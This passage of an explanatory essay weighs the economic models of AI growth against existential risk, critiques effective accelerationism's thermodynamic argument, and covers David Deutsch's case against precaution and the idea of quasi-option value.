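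Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the limit. When AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains and γ is 2, discounting the future less lowers the limit from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. When AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. The second result assumes that the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If people could have the same medicine after 20 years of safety work, they would lose only 20 years of its benefits by waiting, and Bostrom's 2003 argument would apply again.

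Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and spending on safety. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because either gives each person a 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower limits on acceptable risk.

### Letting society pay for safety

Neither Jones's model nor Bostrom's lets society decide how much to spend on safety. Jones's holds the risk fixed, and in Bostrom's the risk falls at a given rate over time. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses. With the code corrected, some pause was worthwhile for certain parameter values. Such results can evidently depend on small details of a calculation.

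Jones's figures suggest that people should be willing to pay a great deal for safety. He values an average American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, about two and a half times a year's consumption. Whether the spending would actually reduce the risk is a separate, empirical question. His later slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), list a paper on how much to spend to reduce the existential risk from AI.

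In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) include safety spending directly in their model. They find that a rational individual would devote substantial resources to safety and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. They conclude that current safety efforts are vastly insufficient.

The most influential model of this kind, in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), supports the case for growth. They argue that faster technological progress can raise the annual risk of catastrophe and still lower the chance that one ever happens. In Aschenbrenner's earlier 2020 version, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains.

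One reason faster growth can lower total risk is that a society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society needs 100 years at its present pace to reach a safe level, and runs a 0.2 percent risk each year until then. Its total risk is about 18 percent. At twice the pace, it gets there in 50 years with a total risk of about 10 percent. If it stops, it never reaches the safe level, and the risk keeps accumulating. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), some earlier models leave out this risk because they assume that stagnation is perfectly safe.

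The other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, the same effect that raises the value of a year of life in Jones's model. Yearly risk then rises while a society is powerful but still fairly poor, and falls once it can afford enough protection, which happens sooner if growth is faster. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops.

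Health spending gives some support to this, since richer societies spend a larger share of their income on it. But people who buy health care get most of the benefit themselves, whereas protection against extinction also helps everyone who did not pay, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could stop the curve from turning down. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion from 2019, similarly objects that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous weapons however rich it is. The United States and the Soviet Union expanded their nuclear arsenals while their people were getting richer, which fits this objection better than it fits the curve.

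Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that faster growth would not reduce the total risk if policy failed badly enough, or if acceleration itself added enough danger. For example, if haste adds a yearly risk of 0.05 percent at the present pace in the illustration, and this added risk quadruples whenever the pace doubles, the total risk is 22 percent at the present pace, 18 percent at double the pace, 22 percent at four times and 35 percent at eight times. It is also 35 percent at half the present pace.

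The 2025 version of the paper similarly concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but above it they must trade safety for wealth. This is a serious objection to a general halt in technology, though it does not support unlimited acceleration. Nobody has measured whether the world is growing faster or slower than the lowest-risk rate.

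*AI acceleration*, an essay in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, uses the model to argue that AI acceleration is the solution to AI risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner stated their 2024 result for "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology alike. If AI advanced much faster than everything else, its dangers could arrive before the wealth and protective technology that are supposed to contain them. Because the result concerns uniform acceleration, the model also does not rule out slowing one dangerous technology while others advance.

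### Slower adoption while society learns

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a single new technology. Society does not know at first how harmful the technology will be, but learns more over time. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

They also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption. A more productive technology would then do more damage if it proved harmful, so society gains more by finding out before coming to depend on it. As Jones notes in discussing their work, the case for delay requires some of the costs to be irreversible. If firms could drop a harmful technology at no cost, there would be little reason to wait. On these assumptions, AI's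 enormous promise, which Andreessen takes as a reason to hurry, favors slower adoption.

Postrel and Wildavsky would question whether people learn anything by waiting, since they think people learn about a technology mainly by using it. If they are right, slow adoption also means slow learning. But society could start with uses where failure would do little damage, and learn from those before trying others.

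In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society cannot invest in safety separately and can only decide how quickly each sector adopts the technology. Unregulated firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best results may come from a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular sectors. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many cases, making firms liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability could work for a biased hiring program but not for a risk of extinction.

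Restricting the use of AI still allows research to continue, and slowing research may delay progress less than it seems to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for when AI reaches a given level of capability, depending on the share of resources that goes into research. If total resources grow exponentially, the formula implies that halving the share delays reaching that level by no more than the time resources take to double. If resources double every year, the delay is at most a year.

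## The thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism

Economists who model growth and extinction treat the pace of technology as a choice. Effective accelerationists, who usually call their movement e/acc, claim that thermodynamics gives an advantage to civilizations that capture more and more energy, and that people should therefore choose to help such civilizations grow.

### From a novel to a founding text

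The name "accelerationism" goes back to Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, in which revolutionaries called Accelerationists want to raise their society to a higher level through technology. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*, the critical theorist Benjamin Noys revived the word in 2010 to describe French philosophers of the 1970s who had wanted to push capitalism to its extreme. The British philosopher Nick Land had taken up similar ideas in the 1990s and, according to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), saw capitalism as a process that would create an artificial superintelligence and make humans extinct.

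The founding text of e/acc is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), a list of short points by two pseudonymous posters, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. They credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X. Verdon started e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements", according to Joe Lonsdale's podcast episode *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that his company, Extropic, had raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics. Andreessen's manifesto had already named both Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the patron saints of techno-optimism.

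### Physical, evolutionary, economic and moral claims

The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis by the American physicist Jeremy England. England proposed that when an outside force keeps pushing on matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that formed by absorbing and dissipating energy especially well. A system dissipates energy when it takes in free energy, which can do work, and gives it off as heat. This increases entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with what an observer can see.

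Beff Jezos and bayeslord build four kinds of claim on this hypothesis.

| Kind of claim | What they claim |
|---|---|
| Physical | The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. |
| Evolutionary | Things that copy themselves do this faster, so life and natural selection are special cases. Intelligence does it faster still, by finding patterns that help an organism to get resources. |
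| Economic | Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilization, so it is itself a form of intelligence. |
| Moral | People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed this process up instead of trying to steer it from above. |

Effective accelerationists call the limit of this process the technocapital singularity. They have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move into nonbiological materials to reach the stars.

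Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. An economist might agree that markets process information well without having any opinion about thermodynamics. The argument also shifts from the physical claim that matter turns free energy into entropy to the moral claim that civilizations turn free energy into "utility". Entropy and utility are different things, since a forest fire converts a great deal of free energy into entropy but is usually of no use to anyone.

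### Crooks's relation

The physical claim rests on a result that the chemist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, considered a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while something outside does work on it. His example is a gas in a cylinder with a moving piston. For any path that the system might take through its microscopic states,

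P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the path adds to the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. The reversed path starts where the original ended, with all the motions reversed and the piston moving the opposite way. A path that adds 10k of entropy is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as its reversal.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online critique of e/acc's physics, describes billiard balls that roll to a stop because of friction with the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would have to return all the heat to the balls as well-aimed kicks. An ordinary shot produces more than 10²⁰k of entropy, so nobody will ever see this happen.

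The word "exponentially" in the physical claim comes from Crooks's relation, but that relation compares a path with its own reversal, not with a different future. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of taking path A, which produces 10k of entropy, and the same chance of taking path B, which produces 20k. B's reversal is then about 22,000 times less likely than A's. B is therefore much harder to undo, even though both paths were equally likely to happen.

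Beff Jezos and bayeslord call their source the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". To physicists, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem is a different result, which applies close to equilibrium. Crooks's result is a fluctuation theorem, and *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) describes it as a detailed version of an earlier relation found by Christopher Jarzynski. Getting the name wrong doesn't affect their argument, but confusing a reversal with an alternative future weakens it.

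### England's comparison of two outcomes

To find out which of two futures is likelier, one can apply a generalized form of Crooks's relation to each and divide one result by the other. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, did this for a system that starts in state I and could end up in either state II or state III. With some simplifying assumptions, they obtained

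ln[P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. The four terms are:

- Internal entropy (Ω): the amount of room that the state takes up among all possible microscopic arrangements. Disordered states are likelier because there are more ways of being in them.
- The kinetic term (R): the probability of getting back to state I in the same time, with the motions and the outside force reversed. It shows how accessible a state is, because a low barrier makes the journey easier in both directions.
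- Average dissipation (Ψ): the entropy that the system gives off to its surroundings on the way, averaged over the likely routes.
- Fluctuations (Φ): a correction for how much the dissipation varies between routes. An engine running in neutral burns fuel without going anywhere, and in a similar way a system can give off heat while it goes round in circles.

Dissipative adaptation concerns the last two terms. If two states have the same internal entropy and are equally accessible, the system is more likely to end in the one it reaches by reliably dissipating more energy. The e/acc argument omits the conditions of equal entropy and equal accessibility.

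Suppose that II and III have equal internal entropy and equal fluctuations. Reaching II dissipates 10 units more, but high barriers lower its kinetic term by 15. The right-hand side is then −5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the system is about 148 times as likely to end in III as in II, even though III is less dissipative. If the barriers lowered the kinetic term by only 5, the right-hand side would be +5 and the odds would favour II by the same ratio. Dissipation alone therefore does not determine which future is more likely, because an exponential advantage from one term can be outweighed by an exponential disadvantage from another.

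The kinetic term is also very hard to calculate. Perunov and colleagues concede that it requires knowing the rates of all the transitions possible in the system, so that "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". They reduce the difficulty by considering only the more likely routes, but the return probabilities remain in the equation. To show the effect of dissipation, they designed a model in which the kinetic terms are equal. A particle sits in the middle valley of three, and an outside force makes the left-hand valley and the ridge between it and the particle rise and fall together, so that returning is equally hard from either side. If the ridges are 20 times as high as the thermal energy, the particle is up to 22,000 times more likely to jump left than right, and a jump to the left at the best moment dissipates 10 units. The model is sound, but we can't assume that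 the kinetic terms are equal in an economy.

### What physicists have said about the theory

England and his colleagues claimed less than e/acc does. They offered their 2014 paper as "the beginnings" of a physical account of adaptation, and argued only that the effect could plausibly appear in large, complicated systems. They thought it "quite a mystery" how matter could get better at absorbing energy without reproduction and natural selection. The abstract of the journal version, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016), mentions "a possible analogy" with how adaptations emerge in living things. In 2014, the Harvard biophysicist Eugene Shakhnovich called England's ideas interesting but "extremely speculative", especially as applied to life.

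The tests so far are mostly simulations, and their results are mixed. Perunov and colleagues reported that a simulated chemical mixture came to resonate at the frequency of the force driving it, and pointed to an experiment in which silver nanorods assembling under coloured light became tuned to that colour. But the physicist Gerald Marsh describes a simulation by England and two colleagues in which the mixture absorbed a lot of work, changed irreversibly, and ended in states that absorbed less than before. In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) calls the link between the theory and actual physical systems "still somewhat controversial". He also reports a referee's warning that a path can be far more likely than its reverse without being more likely than other paths from the same starting point.

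*Quantum dissipative adaptation* (Valente, Brito and Werlang, 2021) extends England's hypothesis to a simple quantum system. It found that the best-adapted state was the one with the history of greatest work absorption, as the hypothesis predicts. According to *On the Emergence of Autonomous Chemical Systems through Dissipation Kinetics*, chemists have found that self-assembling systems can behave very differently depending on their reaction rates. So dissipative adaptation may well be a real effect in some materials, but none of this work gives a reason to think that it governs companies or civilizations.

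### A tree, the Earth and the universe

The theory also requires the system to be in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings at a steady temperature, and an outside force to do work on it. A laboratory dish of bacteria qualifies if someone keeps it warm and shakes it regularly. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation and examines its predictions for three larger systems.

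The first is a tree, sealed off with its soil so that only radiation can get in or out. Sunlight supplies the work, and the surrounding soil and air serve as the heat bath. The leaves store some of the light's energy as sugar, which the tree later burns, so nearly all the energy ends up as heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight warms the bare soil instead and produces about as much entropy. Dissipation therefore does not favour the tree, and closeness to equilibrium, which replaces internal entropy in the published version of England's equation, favours rotting wood.

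The Earth also meets the conditions, with the Sun supplying the work and cold space as the heat bath. It takes in sunlight and radiates heat, and the total would be much the same without life. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much solar energy, yet nothing lives there. Forests absorb more light than sand because they are darker, but dark rock does too. The Earth's chemistry made it different, and that chemistry belongs to the terms that nobody can calculate for a planet.

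The universe as a whole does not meet the conditions, because no known external source supplies it with energy. Ordinary thermodynamics applies, and the universe is slowly using up its free energy. If the universe did favor entropy, life would be a poor way to increase it. Black holes contain more than 10²⁰ times as much entropy as all the stars combined. Throwing nutrients into a black hole produces far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however many times the bacteria divide.

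Accelerationists have a better reply about energy in space than about energy on Earth. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, and much of the rest will travel for billions of years without hitting anything. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would turn that light into low-temperature heat, producing more entropy than an empty solar system. But this does not make such a civilization likely to arise. Whether one arises depends on all the steps in between, including whether humanity survives them.

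### Fisher's theorem

Beff Jezos and bayeslord draw on biology rather than physics to defend their preference for free competition over central control. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection as showing that average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a society must maintain variance to stay adaptable.

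In a population where half the organisms have one offspring each and the other half have three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. If offspring take after their parents, three-quarters of the next generation will belong to the more fertile type, and average fertility will rise to 2.5. But if the differences were due to luck, the average will stay at 2 despite the same variance. The theorem therefore applies only to heritable variance, and strictly only to the part that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes.

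Fisher's theorem also covers only the change that selection causes while the environment stays the same. If a successful population uses up its food, or its competitors improve, its average fitness can fall. The biologist George Price explained this restriction in 1972, after other biologists had for decades read the theorem as a law of steady improvement.

The economist Stan Metcalfe adapted Fisher's theorem to competing firms in 1994. In his model, firms with low costs expand, and the industry's average cost falls faster when costs vary more between firms. Selection also reduces this variation, because once every firm has copied the best method, no differences remain to select among. This supports the accelerationists' view that an economy needs a supply of new experiments.

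But selection can raise fitness while lowering welfare. Suppose that dumping waste in a river reduces a factory's costs. The factories that dump will take market share from those that don't, and average costs will fall, as Metcalfe's model predicts, while the river becomes more polluted. A law against dumping removes variance in one respect and lets factories keep competing in every other. Evolution has the same defect for the animals involved. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs, because their mothers will then bear his own sooner.

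Variety also has a downside, since most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. A species can survive them because a harmful mutation normally kills only the individual that carries it. Rival AI laboratories don't have this protection if a single failure could kill everyone.

### Why anyone should obey the universe

Even a correct theory of how matter behaves would not establish how people ought to act. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morals often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A valid argument for a duty needs at least one premise about what is good or right. A commenter on Beff Jezos's *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, that does not justify withholding treatment.

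The "will of the universe" also leads to a dilemma. If ever greater civilizations are inevitable, they do not need a political movement's help. If people can prevent them, accelerationists have to explain why people should not do so. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a similar point with the example of someone who falls out of an aircraft and cannot choose whether to obey gravity.

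Accelerationists could answer in two ways, but neither supports indifference to existential risk. They could say that the outcome is certain but its timing is not, so people can still bring it about sooner. They would then need a reason to prefer sooner, and Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed counts against such a reason. Alternatively, the universe might only have a bias towards greater civilizations, as the *Notes* put it. In that case the process can fail, and people who value its result have a strong motive to prevent extinction.

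Verdon's slogan "Accelerate or die" suggests a more practical argument. Countries and companies that hold back will lose to rivals that don't, so anyone who wants to survive has to keep up. This argument doesn't assume any duty to the universe, and it is a serious objection to a restriction that only one country adopts, as Ord recognized. But competition can push everyone into a race that none of them wants, and the usual remedy is an agreement that binds all the competitors.

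The moral premise of the *Notes* is that consciousness and intelligence are valuable and ought to spread. Beff Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that the successful machines might be intelligent but feel nothing. They predict that such "zombie" minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but offer no evidence. If they are wrong, unrestricted competition could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing, which would be a disaster by their own standard. They also say that humans would never have evolved if every earlier species had feared the new forms branching off from it. That is true, but it shows only that humans benefited. A species driven to extinction by its descendants would have had good reason to fear them.

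### What remains without the physics

The most useful part of the *Notes* is its criticism of central control, which does not depend on thermodynamics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators use very simple models of a complex and chaotic society. They say that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top harms everything below. In their view, total surveillance would not solve the problem, because officials would still have to simplify what they saw until a human could understand it. Postrel and Wildavsky had made much of this case decades earlier, and Hayek's knowledge problem is its best-known form. The physicist David Deutsch, another optimist about progress, also starts from the growth of knowledge.

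These points are strong objections to Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system and to putting all advanced AI under one project. They are much weaker objections to a rule for a single dangerous activity. An engineer fitting a pressure valve needs to know that the boiler bursts above a certain pressure, not how every molecule in it will move. A regulator may not know the equivalent limit for an AI system, but in a chaotic society it is just as hard to know that free competition will turn out well. The *Notes* describe e/acc as "having faith" in the process of adaptation, which is itself a prediction about the same unpredictable system.

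The argument from variance can even justify some intervention. If one company won the race to superintelligence and came to control nearly everything, the economy would have far less variety than before. Someone who values variance for its own sake would want to prevent this.

### The movement in 2026

By 2026 e/acc was well known outside Silicon Valley, though people often brought it up to criticize it. *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a blog post in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, ranks it among the most influential ideologies today and compares it to a religion that sees acceleration as the natural direction of the universe. Homeland Security Newswire reports that critics call Silicon Valley's accelerationists "Tech-Fascists". Science and Culture Today reports that the philosopher Vincent Lê argued in June 2026 that Land's original ideas differ radically from today's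 accelerationism. The word "accelerationist" also refers to violent racists who hope to hasten society's collapse and have nothing to do with Verdon's movement.

Verdon still uses the physics argument, and Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview from July 2026, spends about 23 minutes on his physics framework. Some sympathizers have always had doubts about it. Turing Church, which endorsed e/acc in 2023, suspected that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, "perhaps very different from today's". Verdon describes e/acc as a framework that other people can copy and modify, like open-source software. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was one of the first to do so, and his version, defensive acceleration, does not rely on the thermodynamic argument.

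## David Deutsch and the objection from unpredictable knowledge

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, wants rapid progress, as the accelerationists do, but does not rely on their thermodynamic arguments. As a fallibilist, he thinks that any belief may be wrong and that knowledge grows when people find and correct errors. His main objection to risk-minimizers, based on an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper, is that they claim to know things about the future that nobody can know.

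### Why nobody can foretell discoveries

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws that let social scientists predict its next stages. He had developed most of the book's arguments by 1935, but they showed only that looking for such laws was a fruitless method. In a 1957 preface, he claimed to have refuted the belief outright with a three-step argument, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper concluded that there could be no "theoretical history" to match theoretical physics, as Herbert Marcuse reported in his 1959 review, *Historical Laws*.

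Deutsch illustrates the second step with nuclear power. In 1900 physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce useful energy. A forecaster would have had to discover the physics before predicting reactors in any detail. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, Deutsch imagines that the forecaster had magically learned about reactors. The forecaster might then have predicted that they would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and so prevent global warming. That prediction would still have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

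An article in the Mises Institute's Mises Wire questions the second step. That step is more convincing when applied to predicting what a discovery will contain than to predicting whether one will happen. In 1962 President Kennedy said that a Moon rocket would need alloys that nobody had yet invented. He could not describe them, but he could reasonably expect engineers to invent them, and they did.

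Deutsch accepts forecasts that follow from a good explanation, which he calls prediction, and rejects those that do not, which he calls prophecy. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because they understand gravity, but the prediction holds only if nobody learns how to move the planet and decides to do it.

### Soluble problems and blind pessimism

Deutsch built a theory of progress on these ideas in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Its central claim, *The Principle of Optimism*, is that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. He reasons that a change in the physical world either breaks a law of physics or is possible for people who know how to bring it about. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids making that person healthy. He concludes that every disease can be cured, except for brain damage that has destroyed the patient's personality. In his view,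 problems are therefore soluble, but they are also inevitable because knowledge will always be incomplete.

The principle does not guarantee that people will find the knowledge they need in time. Deutsch writes that when people fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time". A cure that physics allows cannot help a patient who dies before anyone finds it, and a civilization can also run out of time. Deutsch accepts this, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2022 that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that humanity will get anywhere.

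Deutsch harshly criticizes the precautionary principle, which he calls blind pessimism and defines as "avoiding everything not known to be safe". (He also rejects blind optimism, which is acting as if one knew that nothing bad would happen.) In his view, precaution assumes that new knowledge will do more harm than good, and history suggests the opposite. Past civilizations succumbed to plagues and changes of climate that they could have survived with a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation, and he says none was destroyed by too much science. Caution about new ideas made them less able to avoid such dangers. Modern knowledge may have equally dangerous gaps, so he argues that even a believer in precaution should choose innovation, the policy that would always have helped in the past.

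The historical record is weaker evidence than Deutsch thinks. None of those civilizations could have destroyed itself with science, so we can learn little from their fate about one that can. He also points out that several other human species could create explanations and that all are extinct. But *Homo sapiens* may have outcompeted some of them, in which case its knowledge contributed to their extinction.

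### Probabilities for the far future

Deutsch told Walker that Ord's *The Precipice* has many good arguments and proposals, but that some of it is lost "behind the mist of prophecy". He rejects Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century. He accepts a probability for a collision with an object from the asteroid belt, because astronomers can calculate it from a good explanation, but not for one with an object from the far edge of the solar system or beyond, because nobody has any way to estimate it.

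Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who have discussed these questions together on the podcast *Increments*, made a broader attack in December 2020 on strong longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the very distant future matter most. In *Against longtermism*, Masrani takes an example from its leading defenders, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. A donor with $10,000 could save about three people through the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a life for about $3,500. Greaves and MacAskill then suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.001 percent, and that a quadrillion people are still to come. On those assumptions, giving the $10,000 to AI safety would save 100,000 lives in expectation.

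Masrani objects that the malaria figure comes from careful measurement while the AI figures are made up. Anyone who dislikes the result can assume a larger future population or a different probability, and no evidence will contradict the assumption. Chugg makes a similar charge in a companion essay, *Strong longtermism, irrefutability and moral progress*.

Masrani also claims that expected values for the future are mathematically undefined. In an infinite row of balls that alternate between white and black, half seem to be black. Rearranging the same balls so that two black ones follow each white one makes the proportion seem to be two-thirds. If the black balls are futures in which humanity dies out, the probability of extinction appears to depend on an arbitrary ordering.

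This shows that nobody can find a probability by counting infinitely many futures, but forecasters don't need to count them. Tomorrow's weather also has infinitely many possible outcomes. A meteorologist divides them into wet and dry and gives the wet ones a 30 percent chance, and shuffling the outcomes within each group doesn't change that figure. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020), Zach Freitas-Groff likewise called the point about expected utility "off-base", though he shared Masrani's fear of utopianism. Other critics replied that the argument would rule out forecasting in general, yet people forecast many things better than chance.

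Masrani thinks people should favour the present partly because the future may never arrive. Greaves and MacAskill can accept this reason, since they object only to discounting later people *because* they are later and can still allow for the chance that those people will never exist. Masrani also has to take seriously a chance of catastrophe that he has just called undefined.

These replies do not answer Deutsch's complaint about invented numbers. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded in late 2023, the psychologist Steven Pinker defended numerical forecasts by citing Philip Tetlock. Tetlock found that people who attach numbers to their beliefs and keep revising them do better than pundits. But his forecasters mostly answered questions about the next year or so, and he has found that experts' accuracy falls towards chance about five years ahead.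 His findings therefore give little support to an estimate covering a century, and even less to one covering a quadrillion lives.

However, an argument for precaution can start from an explanation, which is what Deutsch asks for, instead of such an estimate. Biologists have an explanation for engineered viruses, and Deutsch himself says the world is not doing enough to counter artificially caused pandemics.

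### What a slower society would not know

Deutsch objects to risk-minimization because a society that slows down will know less than it could have when it meets the next danger it did not foresee. He thinks fundamental research helps most, because it can protect people from dangers they do not yet know about. For example, in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman worked out how to alter messenger RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Nobody then knew of COVID-19, which would appear in 2019, but their work helped companies develop vaccines against it in under a year.

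The objection is strongest for dangers that caution does not delay, such as an asteroid impact. A dangerous artificial virus, by contrast, can appear only after somebody learns how to make it. Slowing that research delays the danger as well as the remedy, and medicine can advance in the meantime. Deutsch's objection therefore applies much more strongly to a general slowdown than to a restriction on the research that creates the danger.

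Deutsch applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's urn of inventions. He says every white ball people draw *reduces* the number of black ones, because new knowledge makes people more resilient. He concludes that they should draw faster, and he calls Bostrom's remedy "a recipe for totalitarianism" and for the destruction of civilization. But if one discovery can make another safer, the order of discoveries matters as well as the speed, which is why Bostrom wants protective technologies to come first. Suppose a technique for building viruses has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a world without fast vaccines and a 1 percent chance in a world with them. Developing the vaccines first would remove four-fifths of the risk.

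Deutsch came close to saying this when Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more infectious or more deadly. He did not want to stop research just because it might produce new knowledge. But he said scientists might reasonably study how to make laboratories more secure first, and called this a problem of "scheduling". Patel then asked whether society could forbid the existing research until the laboratories met a certain standard. "Yes, in principle, that will be reasonable," Deutsch answered. He added that he was very suspicious of making all laboratories stop, since he suspected that a halt would be unnecessary and the standard inappropriate. He therefore accepts in principle a targeted measure that ends when people have learned enough, but doubts that regulators would design it well.

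Dangers are also unpredictable. If nobody in 1900 could foresee the reactor, nobody could foresee the atomic bomb either. Deutsch admits that the next ball could be black, but says every argument that it *will* be is fallacious. People can have good reason to take precautions without proof that a disaster will happen, just as they can have good reason to buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn down.

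Deutsch's argument, like Postrel's, requires that somebody survive the error. He told Patel that even if people deliberately "unleashed hell all over the world", there would be survivors, who would resolve never to do it again. A commenter on a LessWrong *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity* complained that the book's reasoning would still hold if half the world died tomorrow. Another called this a gross misinterpretation, and Deutsch does regard such suffering as a terrible evil. But his claim that there would be survivors depends on how destructive present weapons are, and it might not hold for future ones.

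### The value of waiting

*The Beginning of Infinity* includes a story about a prisoner, sentenced to death, who gains a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. When a fellow prisoner asks why, he says that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch admires him for leaving room for ideas he cannot yet imagine. But the prisoner can have those ideas only because he has postponed his execution, which would be irreversible.

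Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the concept in 1974, as did Claude Henry separately. It applies to decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. Someone who preserves the wilderness this year can still build on it next year, but building destroys it permanently. Anyone who expects to learn more about what it is worth therefore has a reason to wait, even if they do not mind taking risks. The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: the outcome must be uncertain, something must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn.

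Suppose that using a new technology has a 95 percent chance of producing a gain of 100 and a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. Using it now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Waiting a year reduces the gain by a tenth, to 90. If the year will certainly reveal whether the technology is dangerous, people can then choose to use it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If they learn nothing, waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, which is less than using it at once. (It would be worth 40.5 if delay also shrank the loss by a tenth.) The quasi-option value is 50, the difference between learning everything and learning nothing.

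Most research falls somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that a year's study detects the danger if it exists, and assume there are no false alarms. Waiting is then worth 35.5 + 50q, which beats immediate use when q is above 19 percent, so a fairly poor test is enough to justify the delay. If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, immediate use would be worth −405, and using the technology after a clean test would be worthwhile only if q were above about 83 percent. With a worse test, people would do better not to use the technology at all.

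The argument for delay therefore depends heavily on whether people can learn about a technology without using it. Wildavsky thought that they mostly can't. He is largely right about driverless cars, which engineers need to observe in real traffic, but a city can start with a few dozen and take them off the road if they crash. Drug companies can learn a lot from animals and small groups of volunteers. Researchers can't safely release a pandemic virus even on a small scale, so they have to study it in secure laboratories or study safer related viruses. Developers can run many tests on an AI system before release, but some faults may appear only when millions of people use it.

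Delay can also be irreversible. Deutsch worries that an asteroid might approach from an unexpected direction when humanity has no spacecraft ready to deflect it and too little time to build them. An earlier decision not to develop the technology would then have made deflection impossible.

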